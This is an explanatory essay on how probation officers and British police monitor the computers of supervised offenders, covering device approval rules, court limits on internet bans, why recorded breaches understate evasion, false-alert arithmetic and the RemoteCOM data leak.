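# Does Oversight Weaken as the Supervised Party Grows More Capable? Evidence from Computer Monitoring of Offenders

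## Monitoring software, internet bans and the problem of measuring evasion

In community supervision, probation officers, police or a court oversee a convicted or accused person outside prison under set conditions. Since the 1990s, some courts have included conditions on computer use. A judge may forbid a person to go online, or may allow it only on a device that an officer can inspect. People under such conditions include hackers, spammers, sex offenders who used the internet to find images or victims, and some defendants on bail who have not yet been convicted.

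Probation and pretrial services officers do the monitoring in the US federal system. In England and Wales, the police do much of it under Sexual Harm Prevention Orders. A court can make an order against someone who has a conviction or caution for a listed offence and poses a risk of sexual harm, according to the UK Government's *Guidance on Part 2 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003*. Kelly (2025), in *Sexual Harm Prevention Orders*, notes that breaking an order is a crime and that there is little empirical evidence on whether the orders work.

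### Bans, filters and monitoring software

Officers and courts have three basic tools. One is a ban, the strictest form of internet restriction (any court condition that forbids or limits a person's use of devices or the internet). *Criminal Forfeiture and Restriction-of-Use Orders in Sentencing High Tech Offenders* (Smith, 2004) collected 240 sentenced cases of computer crime from Australasia, Europe and the United States. Courts had restricted or confiscated computers in 33 of them, issuing 58 separate orders: 22 on internet use, 14 on using computers, 12 on possessing them, 7 for monitoring and 3 for forfeiture.

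Appeal courts struck down about a third of the 58. In one case, a US appeals court overturned a ban on networked computers because the man had worked as an information systems technologist and would have struggled to find a job without them. In Britain, the CPS's guidance for prosecutors, *Rape and Sexual Offences*, also reports a ruling that a blanket internet ban is appropriate only in the most exceptional cases.

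A filter blocks some material and can run on the device, on the home router or at the internet provider. The officer can block a list of forbidden sites, which leaves the person fairly free, or allow only a list of permitted sites, which leaves very little freedom. A filter can work without anyone watching, but monitoring software, which records activity on the supervised person's device and sends alerts to an officer, is of little use unless somebody reads what it collects. Depending on the product, it may log searches, messages and keystrokes or take screenshots.

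The U.S. Courts' *Cybercrime-Related Conditions*, a menu of conditions for federal judges and officers, lists four operating systems that commonly available monitoring software can handle: Windows, Mac OS, Android and iOS. The software does not cover games consoles, voice assistants or most smart appliances. Officers therefore also search devices by hand, both to look for forbidden material and to check that the software is still running and that nobody has changed the settings.

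### Why the supervised person's skill matters

The same menu describes these conditions as a way to help supervise "technically proficient individuals". Sherman (2000), in *Introduction to Cyber Crime*, a bulletin for US federal probation staff, had already warned that people charged with computer crimes can have skills "far beyond" those of the most technically able officer. One of his cases involved a man awaiting trial for sending child abuse images. The court barred him from using a computer while he lived with his mother, a computing teacher, and barred her from using one at home, but nobody settled how an officer would check that he complied.

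People under these conditions vary in computer skill. Sherman reports that a probation office in northern Ohio counted 28 computer offenders over a year, ranging from bank tellers with minimal skills to hackers. In principle, one could test whether oversight weakens as skill increases by comparing how well supervision works for the least and most skilled offenders.

Practitioners mostly expect monitoring to work less well on technically skilled offenders. Smith thought that such offenders could hide their activities from most probation officers who lacked full training in computer forensics. McDaniel, a serving US probation officer, lists a "knowledge gap" among the reasons monitoring fails in his slide deck *Managing Sex Offenders in the Digital Age*, and tells officers that they will always be at least one step behind. These are informed opinions. Smith said he had too few cases for quantitative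 research, and McDaniel labels his slides as personal views.

People who study the oversight of artificial intelligence face a related problem, which is how a weaker overseer can reliably check an AI system stronger than itself. Their field is called scalable oversight. An overseer here means the person or system that checks another's conduct, together with its tools and legal powers. Most of their evidence comes from experiments. Unlike those experiments, community supervision offers decades of practice in which the watched party had real reasons to hide and sometimes knew more than the watcher.

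### What "effective" and "capable" can mean

Supervision could be effective in four ways. It could reduce the number of breaches, meaning acts that break a condition, whether or not anyone notices them. It could raise the detection rate, which is the share of all breaches that the overseer discovers. It could help the overseer discover breaches sooner, or it could reduce harm.

McDaniel defines monitoring as a set of efforts meant to "create a perception of containment", so a program that catches almost nothing might still prevent many breaches if the person believes it works. Supervision can also catch many violations without significantly reducing reoffending. CrimeSolutions' *Texas Intensive Supervision Parole Houston and Dallas* summarises a study of parolees in Houston, some of whom were supervised much more closely than others. After a year, 81% of the closely supervised group had a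 technical violation on record (a broken rule of supervision, such as a missed appointment), against 33% of the comparison group. Rearrests and reconvictions did not differ significantly. CrimeSolutions scores the violations as a negative effect of the programme, though an officer whose job is to find violations might score them as a success.

The speed of detection can be measured, at least for arrests. Hyatt and Barnes studied more than 800 high-risk probationers, some of them under intensive supervision. If closer supervision exposes crime faster, the intensively supervised group should have been arrested sooner. But in their LSE summary, *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (2015), Hyatt and Barnes report that the number of days to first arrest was almost identical in the two groups.

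Harm is the hardest of the four to measure because breaches vary so much in seriousness. Under the federal conditions, buying a games console without approval is a breach, and so is using a hidden phone to contact a child. A count gives both the same weight, so an officer could achieve a high detection rate by catching almost nothing but unapproved consoles.

Capability also includes more than technical skill. A supervised person may have patience, money, or knowledge of how officers monitor people. Patience may matter more than it first seems. McDaniel holds that sex offenders struggle with impulse control and recommends delays over barriers, and a delay is more likely to stop an impulsive programmer than a patient novice. Someone with money can buy an undisclosed device, meaning a phone or computer the overseer doesn't know about, and using one takes no special skill. Supervised people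 tend to learn how officers monitor them through experience, for example by seeing what an officer opens first over several inspections.

Officers can supplement their own knowledge with software and outside help. The University of Denver Magazine describes Field Search, a free forensic program that lets non-technical officers quickly scan an offender's computer. Bowker (2012), in *Cybercrime Handbook for Community Corrections*, observes that many probation and parole officers turn to law enforcement for the skills they lack.

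Where a US federal court has ordered the relevant conditions, an officer can search devices unannounced and without suspicion, require a list of every device and account, and forbid any device that the software cannot monitor. A person who refuses a search based on reasonable suspicion risks going back to prison. Because of these powers, even an officer who cannot read a log file is not clearly the weaker party.

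Courts limit these powers. An Australian court struck out a condition that let police search a drug offender at any hour, any number of times and without grounds, because it gave them too much control over her life. The capability gap, the difference in relevant ability between the supervised party and the overseer, therefore depends on jurisdiction and budget as well as computer skills.

### Recorded breaches and actual breaches

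Suppose an agency wants to know whether its skilled clients evade supervision more than the others. (Evasion is a deliberate attempt to commit a breach without being detected.) The agency has records of discovered breaches and nothing else. If each person who breaches does so once, and every recorded breach is genuine, then

recorded breach rate = breach rate × detection rate

The agency knows the left-hand side. It needs to know the two quantities on the right, and one equation cannot supply both.

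Recorded breaches can mislead when officers detect a smaller share of them among skilled people. In an invented example, 40 of 100 supervised people with low technical skill breach their conditions, as do 40 of 100 with high skill. Officers detect 80% of the breaches in the low-skill group and 20% in the high-skill group, so they record 32 and 8. The high-skill group has a quarter as many recorded breaches, although both groups behaved identically.

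The same files could also reflect a real difference in behavior. If officers detect 80% of breaches in both groups and only 10 of the skilled people breach, the record again shows 32 and 8. This is plausible, since a person with a marketable skill may have a job to lose. Explanations between these two would also fit the record.

| Invented groups of 100 people | People who breach | Detection rate | Recorded breaches |
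|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| High skill, equally likely to breach but better hidden | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| High skill, less likely to breach and no better hidden | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| High skill, a bit of both | 20 | 40% | 8 |

With 8 recorded breaches and no other information, the true number in the skilled group could be anything from 8 to 100.

Repeated breaches complicate the calculation. If a person breaches *k* times and each breach has an independent chance *d* of discovery, the chance that officers discover at least one is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*. At a detection rate of 20%, a person who breaches ten times has an 89% chance of appearing in the record. Trainers at the National Law Enforcement and Corrections Technology Center, a US body that taught officers to search computers, used roughly this reasoning when they compared a computer check to a drug test, which a user may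 beat a few times but not forever.

The drug-test comparison is weak because it assumes that each violation has an independent chance of being detected. A drug user who escapes one test may be caught by the next, but a person who has found a method the software cannot detect may never be caught, however often they use it. If skill gives people such methods, the comparison fails for the people it most needs to cover. Records of those whom officers eventually caught cannot settle whether it does.

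Criminologists have argued for years about how to estimate the "dark figure", the crimes that happen but never enter the statistics. Nicholas Scurich and Richard John built a simulation of sexual reoffending in which, in effect, the observed rate equals the actual rate times the probability that someone reports the offence times the probability that a report leads to conviction. They tried reporting rates of 15%, 35% and 100%, and conviction rates of 25%, 50% and 75%. Under these assumptions, the actual rate is between 1.3 and about 27 times the observed rate.

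In the original model, an observed reconviction rate of 25% over 25 years was consistent with an actual reoffending rate anywhere from 32% to 90%. Rice Lave, Prescott and Bridges (2021), in *The Problem with Assumptions*, objected that the conclusions simply follow from the probabilities the modellers chose. Scurich and John (2025), in *Relative Impact of Underreporting and Desistance on the Dark Figure*, replied that their critics could not agree on better ones, since one thought a 25% conviction rate was too high while Rice Lave and colleagues thought the whole range was too low.

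Both camps accept that recorded crime falls short of actual crime, but neither has a trustworthy detection rate, which matters most when detection is poor. Scurich and John found that cutting the charge rate from 50% to 25% raised their estimate of actual reoffending far more than cutting it from 100% to 75%. Dividing by 75% instead of 100% raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.33, while dividing by 25% instead of 50% raises it from 2 to 4. An agency supervising skilled evaders would be working at the low detection rates where the estimate is most sensitive.

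The formula also makes the experiments on intensive supervision harder to interpret. Closer supervision might deter some people from offending and catch more of those who still do. If it cut the share who offend from 40% to 25% and raised detection from 50% to 80% (invented figures again), recorded offending would stay at 20% and the programme would appear to have no effect. A chief probation officer described the effect on detection when he told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that intensive supervision "can turn up more delinquent behavior than routine supervision".

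The Houston figures give a rough upper bound on the share of violators that ordinary supervision detects. Intensive supervision recorded violations for 81% of its group, and ordinary supervision for 33%. If both groups broke rules at the same rate, at least 81% of each committed a violation, so ordinary supervision detected at most about 41% of violators. The assumption of equal rates is generous, because intensive programmes often add rules as well as visits, which gives people more rules to break.

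### Does intelligence help people avoid arrest?

One way to measure evasion is to ask people what crimes they committed and compare their answers with police records. Researchers have done this to study intelligence, the closest trait to computer skill with a body of research behind it, and their results conflict. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) used a large American survey that followed adolescents into adulthood, and found that people with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest for the crimes they committed. *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) compared two groups of 13-year-old delinquents in New Zealand, one known to the police and one not. The groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored below children with no history of delinquency.

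Both findings can be right. Thirteen-year-olds may get caught largely by luck, while adults have had time to use their ability to become more cautious. Self-reports are also flawed because a person who hides things well from the police may hide them from a researcher too.

Studies without self-reports have trouble separating how often people offend from how often they are caught. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* (Allen, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2024) followed 254 young men for five years after their release from a juvenile facility in New Mexico. Police rearrested 164 of them for a felony, and each additional IQ point was associated with a rearrest rate about 2 to 3% lower. Allen and colleagues suggest that intelligence may protect against risky decisions or may help people avoid getting caught, but their arrest data cannot distinguish between the two. Similarly,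 an agency that found fewer recorded breaches among its programmers would not know whether they broke the rules less often or were better at avoiding detection.

### What case reports leave out

Much of the evidence on evasion of computer monitoring comes from court judgments, news stories and officers' anecdotes. Smith found his 33 cases through legal databases, the media and secondary sources. That is a sensible way to study sentencing law, but it has a serious flaw for studying evasion. A breach normally reaches a judgment or a newspaper only after someone discovers it, so nearly all the evaders in the literature are people who were caught.

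In the invented example, 80 people breach and 40 of them appear in the files, 32 of whom are from the low-skill group. A researcher who read every file would conclude that 80% of evaders are technically unskilled, when the true share is 50%. She would also learn about only 8 of the 40 skilled evaders, and those 8 may well have been caught because they were careless. News coverage has the opposite bias, because a hacker who outwits his probation officer is more newsworthy than a man with a second phone. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so researchers cannot assume that the two cancel out.

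Confessions provide a partial measure of undetected offending. Scurich and John describe a study by Kelley and colleagues of 189 men whom Wisconsin had committed to custody as sexually violent predators. The researchers compared official records with what the men disclosed in questionnaires and polygraph examinations. Before a man's first arrest for a sexual offence, the authorities had acted on offences against an average of 22.6% of his victims. After release the figure was 36.2%, and it did not keep rising with later convictions. The detection rate therefore rose once the authorities knew who these men were, but they still missed offences against nearly two thirds of the victims. However, every man was in the sample because the state had caught him, and three quarters had a further detected offence after their first release. The figures cannot include men who offended again and escaped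 notice altogether, so the detection rate for the whole population of offenders may be lower than either number.

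## How US probation officers monitor computers and phones

US federal probation officers supervise technically skilled clients mainly by limiting which machines they may use. An officer might not understand what a programmer is doing on a home-built computer, but could supervise that person on an ordinary Windows laptop whose settings the officer had chosen. The federal courts call this approach cybercrime management.

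### Approved devices only

U.S. Courts offer judges fourteen conditions to choose from. One, which applies in every cybercrime management case, requires people under supervision to list every account and every device they own or can get access to. They also need the officer's approval before getting another.

The list makes part of the officer's job much easier, because having an unlisted phone is a breach whatever is on it. Anyone can check whether a client's phone is on the list, whereas working out what the client did on it can take forensic training.

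This general condition does not authorise monitoring or searches, so a judge has to add those separately. For ordinary devices, the judge decides whether to allow internet access and whether to require monitoring software. The officer can configure each machine before approving it, choosing its settings and the hardware and programs it may have. Checking later that nobody has changed this setup is easier than understanding everything on the machine.

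The courts call a device "standard" if commonly available software can monitor it. Devices running Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, don't qualify because, according to the menu, nobody can monitor Linux "in any practical manner". A programmer may therefore have to switch to a system that the officer's software can monitor. Officers assess consoles, smart televisions and other non-standard devices one at a time and may forbid those that pose a substantial risk. Judges can also limit a person to two standard devices, because managing several takes a lot of an officer's time.

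The approach leaves two large gaps, the first of which is computers that belong to someone else. People under these conditions may use cash machines and public kiosks, and with approval they may use an employer's computer for its intended purpose. Officers cannot monitor, configure or search any of these. Someone with marketable computer skills is more likely than most to spend the working day on an employer's computer.

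The other gap is undisclosed devices. Officers can inspect devices without suspicion, but this power does not let them search a client's house for a second phone. To search the house, an officer must reasonably suspect that the client has breached a condition of supervision and that the house contains evidence of the breach. The officer usually also needs approval from a supervisor and the chief probation officer.

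A full ban on personal computer use is available "only in rare cases", where the risk of harm is great or the person has repeatedly broken lighter conditions. Even then, the person may use public terminals and an employer's computers.

If this strategy works, technical skill should matter less. A skilled client who cannot defeat the software on the approved laptop has to hide a second device to evade monitoring, as an unskilled client would. The strategy fails if skilled clients can defeat the software without leaving signs that a search would find. The federal courts aim only for "reasonable assurance" that a device complies, and warn that the strengths and weaknesses of monitoring software vary between operating systems.

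### What officers say about their own limits

Some officers have long argued that they can supervise people who know more about computers than they do. In *Supervising the Cyber Criminal* (2001), Brian Kelly, then a senior probation officer in New York, wrote that effective supervision "need not be limited" by the officer's own computer skill. He thought only a small part of the work required advanced knowledge, and he considered the home visit the most valuable method. During a visit, an officer can look for hardware the client did not list. Credit card statements may show payments to an internet provider the client never mentioned.

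Two of his examples support him. One offender used stolen names and social security numbers to open credit accounts online. The officer had already arranged for the postal service to record the offender's incoming mail, and the stolen names turned up in those records. Another offender, who owed considerable restitution, claimed to be an office manager with no stake in the employment agency where they worked, but a public register showed that the offender's husband owned the agency's web address. Neither discovery took much computing knowledge. However, both offenders left traces outside their own computers, and an offender who left no traces would not have appeared in the article.

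Newville (2001), in *Cyber Crime and the Courts*, was less confident. He worked on computer systems for the federal courts in western Texas, and thought only a handful of officers in the country knew enough to begin to deal with these cases. He advised matching the conditions to the skills of both the defendant and the staff who would do the monitoring. He also warned that people with minimal computer skills could easily defeat many of the programs then sold for blocking websites, which would mean a defendant didn't need to know more than the officer to get past them.

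Newville's experience also suggests that some people with a lot to hide do not hide it well. He observed that sex offenders who collect child abuse images often keep diaries and rarely conceal their collections in sophisticated ways. In one Florida case, an officer received a tip that a man might be offending again, got permission to search his computer, and found a diary in which the man had recorded his abuse of several children.

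By 2014 a national working group of fourteen officers was trying to write a common policy. One member, Kathleen Horvatits, told U.S. Courts that there would be cases where someone's knowledge "surpasses our ability to monitor them" (*Working Group Seeks Ways to Pull Plug on Cybercrime*, 2014). Officers might then have to persuade a judge to ban that person from using a computer. Another member, Jonathan Muller, called computer forensics "a perishable skill" and said that some districts lacked the time or money to maintain it. Officers who rarely supervise skilled computer users may therefore be out of practice when one arrives. The group considered hiring a national contractor to do the monitoring.

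McDaniel's 2017 training slides, the source of the phrase "knowledge gap", contain the most practical advice. McDaniel tells officers to find out how much a client knows, through an interview and a questionnaire, before monitoring starts, and then to limit the number and complexity of the client's devices. He also wants officers to enlist spouses, employers and friends, and to consider how each helper's technical knowledge compares with the client's. This matters because a husband who reads his wife's activity reports is also overseeing her, and he may know less about computers than either she or the officer does.

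McDaniel summarizes the research as showing "Minimal (no?)" evidence that computer bans affect reoffending by sex offenders. He recommends using total bans sparingly and temporarily, as the first of five stages that end with the client and the people around them taking full responsibility. He also warns that clients weigh the burdens of supervision against its benefits and will get around it if the burdens are too great. If he is right, stricter rules could increase evasion, and banning a skilled client from computers may lead that client to use a hidden one.

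He thinks officers can rely too heavily on software and neglect inspections, interviews and visits. He includes a lack of activity among the things to look for in the monitoring data. This sign is useful because a client who uses a hidden phone may leave the approved one idle, which an officer can notice without technical training. A careful client could keep using both.

Brian Kelly and Horvatits disagree less than they seem to. An officer who knows little about computers may be able to detect a breach that produces a parcel, a bill or an extra phone, but may miss one that happens entirely inside an approved laptop. How much the capability gap matters should therefore depend on which kind of breach is more common, and none of these officers gives figures. Newville complained that the courts had no organised way even to count their computer-related cases. More than twenty years later, there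 still seem to be no public figures on how often judges revoke the release of people with monitored devices, which can send them back to prison.

### Limits on banning people from the internet

Horvatits's last resort requires a judge's agreement, and the law limits what judges can order. A special condition of supervised release (supervision after a federal prison term) must be reasonably related to purposes such as deterrence and public protection, and must not restrict liberty more than those purposes reasonably require.

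Regional appeals courts, known as circuits, have applied this test differently. The D.C. Circuit (2010) struck down a condition that barred a man from using a computer "for any reason", even though he had used one to send sexual messages to a police officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. According to Mitchell Hamline's summary of *United States v. Holena* (2018), the Third Circuit reversed a lifetime computer ban on a man who had already broken several internet conditions. It found the conditions contradictory and stricter than necessary.

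In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use many social networking sites. Packingham had already finished his sentence, so lower courts had to decide how far the ruling protected people still under supervision. The Second Circuit rejected an internet ban, according to Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Reverses Internet Ban Condition of Supervised Release As Substantively Unreasonable*. The Eleventh Circuit upheld an internet restriction in 2020 despite *Packingham*, according to The Federal Docket's *Supervised Release*. Judges still impose bans, and appeals courts overturn some of them. In October 2025, the Tenth Circuit threw out a lifetime internet ban because the trial judge had not explained it, according to The Federal Docket.

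Hutt (2019) estimated in *Offline* that internet and social media bans affected tens of thousands of people under supervision. One of them was a man whose crimes had nothing to do with the internet, but his parole conditions stopped him from sharing videos of his work online.

Judges sometimes treat an offender's technical skill as a reason to ban internet access. *United States of America, Appellee, v. Jeffrey A. Johnson, Defendant-appellant* (Jacobs, 2006) describes an aerospace engineer who had used the internet in the 1990s to meet children for sex. His probation office first offered to relax a ban on computer use if he accepted monitoring software, but he objected. A treatment clinic then expelled him, partly because he would not agree to stay off the internet, and the probation office asked for a ban on any computer with internet access. The trial judge agreed, partly out of fear that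 Johnson, a computer expert, could get around any lesser restriction.

The Second Circuit upheld that ban. In a later case, the Second Circuit (2023) explained that it had allowed a complete ban where, if a lighter restriction failed, the man would most likely find and lure children online. It had overturned a ban where the man would most likely download and share abuse images. Judges therefore consider what would happen if a person evaded monitoring, as well as how likely that is.

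If judges ban skilled people from the internet while letting others use monitored laptops, the two groups' recorded breach rates are not comparable. Checking the weather online would breach an engineer's ban but not the conditions of a novice with an approved laptop. Skilled people could have more recorded breaches even if they behaved the same way as the others and hid nothing.

### Four revocations in *United States v. Ellis*

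Breaches of supervised release can be ordinary, as Robert Ellis's case shows. He had North Carolina convictions for possessing and sharing child abuse images, and later served a federal sentence for failing to register as a sex offender. Judge Quattlebaum (2024) recounted in *United States of America v. Robert Dale Ellis* that the trial court then revoked his supervised release four times. The early breaches involved leaving the district without permission, losing contact with his officer and missing treatment.

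At the second revocation, Ellis admitted, after failing a polygraph test, that he had looked at pornography every day on devices his officer had not approved. Prosecutors pointed out that, because he had used an unauthorised device, nobody could know exactly what he had viewed. An undisclosed device therefore helps its user even after the officer learns of it, because the monitoring software has no record of what happened on it.

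After the third revocation, the judge banned Ellis from the internet altogether. The Fourth Circuit struck down the ban in 2021, finding no evidence that the internet had played a part in his crimes. The breaches behind the third revocation had also been offline, such as travelling without permission and failing to cooperate with treatment. While his appeal was pending, his officer had caught him with another unapproved device, which led to the fourth revocation.

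This time the judge required Ellis to get approval for every internet device he used outside work. The judge reasoned that officers needed to know which devices he had "so that they know what to check", and that they could refuse any with software likely to interfere with their checks. Ellis argued that this amounted to a ban, because an officer could refuse every device. The Fourth Circuit upheld the condition 2–1 in 2024. Judge Gregory, dissenting, thought that without the approval clause the condition was a ban on personal internet use. Quattlebaum replied that by the same reasoning Ellis was "banned" from living anywhere, since he also needed approval for his address.

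The decision protects the device list that cybercrime management depends on, but makes it harder for judges in that circuit to impose outright bans. The four revocations are weak evidence about skill because none of the breaches required any, but they show that an unskilled client can keep breaking device rules after repeated prison terms. By his third hearing, Ellis had received 19 months in prison for breaking his conditions, compared with 15 months for the federal crime that put him under supervision.

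### The RemoteCOM leak

Many officers leave the monitoring to private companies. RemoteCOM sells a program called SCOUT that records keystrokes, takes screenshots and alerts an officer when the client types certain words. In September 2025 someone posted the company's data on a cybercrime forum. Mikael Thalen of Straight Arrow News analysed the leak, and the blog post *Company that sells software for monitoring sex offenders, terrorists, and hackers* (Dissent, 2025) quotes his main findings. The data indicated that officers in 49 states used the service. One file held 6,896 entries for people in the justice system, and another covered nearly 14,000 people whom SCOUT was monitoring or had monitored.

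Hackread's *Hack of US Surveillance Provider RemoteCOM Exposes Court Data* reports that the client file also contained more than 380,000 alerts, some triggered by words such as "Nazi" or "sex". That comes to about 27 per client, but the number is hard to interpret because nobody has reported the period it covers. It would mean about one alert a fortnight over one year, or fewer than three a year over ten years. The number of clients is also a little uncertain, since Malwarebytes' *Sex offenders, terrorists, drug dealers, exposed in spyware breach* (2025) reports that one officer had the app installed on the phones of a sister-in-law and a fiancé.

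The records also label some clients as "tech savvy". Together with the alert counts, this label comes close to the data needed to test whether skill affects detection, but such a test would show little. The label reflects somebody's opinion of the client, and officers may set up stricter monitoring for clients who have it. Fewer alerts for "tech savvy" clients would be as ambiguous as fewer recorded breaches. An alert also doesn't establish a breach, and the press accounts do not report how many alerts led an officer to one.

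Fees may give clients a reason to hide devices. Hackread found a handout in the leak that listed charges of $50 to install the software on a computer, $30 to install it on a phone, and $35 a month for each device. A client who pays in full for one laptop and one phone spends $920 in the first year. A client who hides a phone avoids both the monitoring and the fees for it. Federal judges can order people to pay all or part of the cost according to their means, which should weaken this incentive for the poorest.

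### Why most alerts may be false

When breaches are rare, even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts, meaning warnings about activity that breaks no condition. In a hypothetical example, an agency monitors 100 people for 100 days, and breaches occur on 20 of the 10,000 client-days. The software flags 90% of the days with a breach and wrongly flags 5% of the other days. It sends 18 genuine alerts and 499 false ones, so about 96.5% of the alerts are false.

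If *b* is the share of days with a breach, *d* the share of those days that the software flags, and *f* the share of innocent days that it flags, then

share of alerts that are genuine = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is small, the share of alerts that are real breaches depends mostly on *f*. A program that caught every breach would barely increase that share, while one that gave a tenth as many false alarms on days without a breach would increase it a great deal.

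| Invented example: 10,000 client-days, 20 with a breach | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of breach days and 5% of innocent days | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Flags every breach day and 5% of innocent days | 20 | 499 | 3.9% |
| Flags 90% of breach days and 0.5% of innocent days | 18 | 50 | 26.5% |
| Skilled clients: flags 20% of breach days and 5% of innocent days | 4 | 499 | 0.8% |

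The last row shows the result if skilled clients breach just as often but hide most of their breaches from the software. Their officer would receive 503 alerts, compared with 517 for the group whose breaches the software mostly catches, a difference too small for any officer to notice. A steady flow of alerts can therefore make monitoring look effective when it is missing most breaches.

False alerts also use up officers' time. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the 517 alerts in the first row take 43 hours and include 18 genuine ones. An officer who can read only one in five, chosen at random, will see about four of the 18. The software flagged 90% of the breaches, but the software and officer together detect only 18%.

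The 5% error rate is a guess, and SCOUT's real rate is not public. At that rate a client would collect 27 alerts in about a year and a half, which is a plausible length of time to be monitored, but a lower error rate over a longer period would produce the same total. The example also treats every alert as either right or wrong. An officer might learn something useful about a sex offender's state of mind from an alert about the word "sex", even if it concerned nothing forbidden. McDaniel wants officers to learn their clients' patterns, and alerts that reveal no breach could help with that.

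If a client breaks the rules on an approved device every day, most alerts will be genuine. Ellis, however, used unapproved devices for his daily viewing, and monitoring software cannot send alerts from a device it is not installed on.

### When the monitor is hacked

Supervision in these cases depends on RemoteCOM's servers as well as on the officer and the program on the client's phone. The hacker, who used the name "wikkid", called the intrusion "one of the easiest" they had carried out, according to Malwarebytes. RemoteCOM's training manual lists hackers among the people SCOUT can track, so the company needs to be able to keep hackers out of its systems, and on this evidence it could not. None of the reports suggests that wikkid was a client, so the case does not show a supervised person defeating supervision.

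RemoteCOM told Dissent that the intruder had reached one server and "contact information only", which is hard to reconcile with press reports that the files included criminal charges and hundreds of thousands of alerts. Thalen checked the data by calling a number listed for a man charged with terrorism. The man's sister answered and confirmed that RemoteCOM had been on his phone. The call supports the authenticity of one client record but does not verify the total number of alerts.

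Reading a monitor's records is less serious than changing them. An intruder who could delete alerts or switch off the software could hide violations from every officer who relied on it, but there is no report that this happened. Reading the records can still help people evade supervision, because past alerts show what the software flags. The leaked training manual may also help.

Spytech, like RemoteCOM, has had a data breach. It makes two of the commercial monitoring programs that McDaniel had presented to officers as options. Have I Been Pwned's *Spytech Data Breach* describes the breach, which occurred in July 2024. The stolen data included browsing histories and the keywords that purchasers were monitoring. Spytech sells to the public, and the account does not show that any of the affected computers belonged to people under supervision.

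The RemoteCOM leak also gave clients information about their officers, including names, work addresses and phone numbers. Officers normally know far more about their clients than the clients know about them. Hackread warned that the leak could lead to threats against officers and their families. An officer who feels threatened may be slower to report a client's violation.

Relying on one company also means that a flaw in SCOUT could affect clients in 49 states at once, whereas an officer who misses a client's second phone affects only one case. One skilled person could find the flaw and share it with others who have no technical skill.

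## Remote monitoring of sex offenders by British police

British police use much the same monitoring software as US probation officers, mainly on people convicted of online sexual offences against children. The officers who do the monitoring, known as offender managers, supervise registered sex offenders, who must give the police details such as their address, their bank accounts and any names they use online. Registration lasts at least two years and can last for life, so many of these people finished their sentences long ago.

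England and Wales had 73,047 registered sex offenders in March 2025, up 48% in ten years, according to *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse* (2026), a report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. Part of the rise is due to the growth of online offending.

### How an alert reaches the police

*One of the tools in the toolbox* (Lilley, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bedfordshire, describes software that runs constantly in the background of a person's device. When the software detects a violation, it takes a screenshot and sends it to a secure server, where someone can review it remotely.

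Simple monitoring software searches for set words. *Force using new software app to monitor sex offenders' online behaviour* (Jacques, 2021) reports that Nottinghamshire Police began installing an app in January 2021 that also checks for images and behaviour that would break a Sexual Harm Prevention Order, such as sexualised chat on a forum. Some products let the police add their own terms, such as the name of a child they think the offender is targeting. Any word list will produce false alerts, as may happen when a man writes to his solicitor about his conviction, and will miss conversations in slang that isn't on the list.

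An outside company may see an alert before the police do. With a product called eSafe, a company monitors each device under a reference number and tells the local force when it sees an infringement, according to an interviewee who spoke to the trade website Corrections1. This saves officers time and protects the offender's privacy. But the first reviewer knows nothing about the offender's history, and the officer who does may never see material the company decides not to pass on.

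Police Scotland adopted a monitoring program from Future Digital, a company in Dorset. Ross Kelly, in *Child Protection Software to be Deployed by Police Scotland*, quotes the company's claim on its website that the program captures data silently, so the user "cannot try to subvert it". Silent capture does make it harder for an offender to work out which words the program flags, but an officer who turns up to ask about a particular search reveals one of them.

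The police depend on the offender to report new devices. Dorset Police said in response to a freedom of information request that a person under a court order usually has three days to tell the force about a new device, after which an officer may install the monitoring software.

Orders can also forbid a person to delete their browsing history. Like the US list of approved devices, this rule gives officers something simple to check, because an empty history on a phone in daily use looks suspicious. The registration rules help less. The Home Secretary asked Creedon, a former chief constable, to review the whole system, and his 2023 *Independent review into the police-led management of registered sex offenders* suggested adding email addresses and telephone numbers to the details that people must give. In 2026 HMICFRS found that the Home Office was still considering his recommendations.

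### From a Home Office trial to most forces

The Tribune (2002) reported that the Home Office was assessing a program that could record suspicious activity and stop people from swapping sexually explicit messages. It also reported that an American pilot had gone so well that all convicted offenders with computers now had to install the program as a condition of parole. This requirement cannot have applied nationwide, because federal judges impose such conditions case by case.

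The 2002 program stored its evidence on the offender's own hard drive. In principle, an offender could have destroyed it before an officer arrived, either through technical skill or by smashing the drive. Newer programs avoid this problem by sending each capture to a server.

Trials continued for years. In 2008 Thames Valley Police planned to put filtering software on offenders' computers, starting in Buckinghamshire, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *Sex offenders' PCs to be blocked* (2008). Surrey Police ran a six-month pilot of monitoring software, which was written up in 2010. Police Scotland started with powers to monitor 37 people and planned to install the software on the computers of up to 19. Ross Kelly puts the cost of installing it at only £40 a computer.

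At the time of Lilley's research, 17 of the UK's 45 forces used remote monitoring. Smoothwall's *Offender Monitoring for UK Police Forces*, a sales page for eSafe, now lists 37 of 44 forces as customers and more than 7,500 people under active monitoring. The counts are not quite comparable, because Lilley included forces using any such software and Smoothwall includes only its own customers. If the company's figure is right, the share of forces using remote monitoring has risen from 38% to at least 84%.

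Even so, the 7,500 people monitored equal only about a tenth of the number on the register in England and Wales, and a smaller share of the UK total. Unmonitored offenders would make a poor comparison group for a study, because the police and courts choose whom to monitor and presumably choose people they worry about.

Smoothwall also says it provides 20 to 30 statements of evidence a month to support prosecutions, which is 240 to 360 a year, or six to ten per force. If each statement concerned a different person, they would cover at most 5% of the people monitored. HMICFRS quotes a much lower official reoffending rate, with 0.3% of adults who committed a sexual offence in 2023 committing another within a year.

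The statements also support prosecutions for breaking an order, which need not involve a new sexual offence, and monitored people may be riskier than average. The figures therefore do not establish that the software uncovers offending that the police otherwise miss. They also do not give the detection rate.

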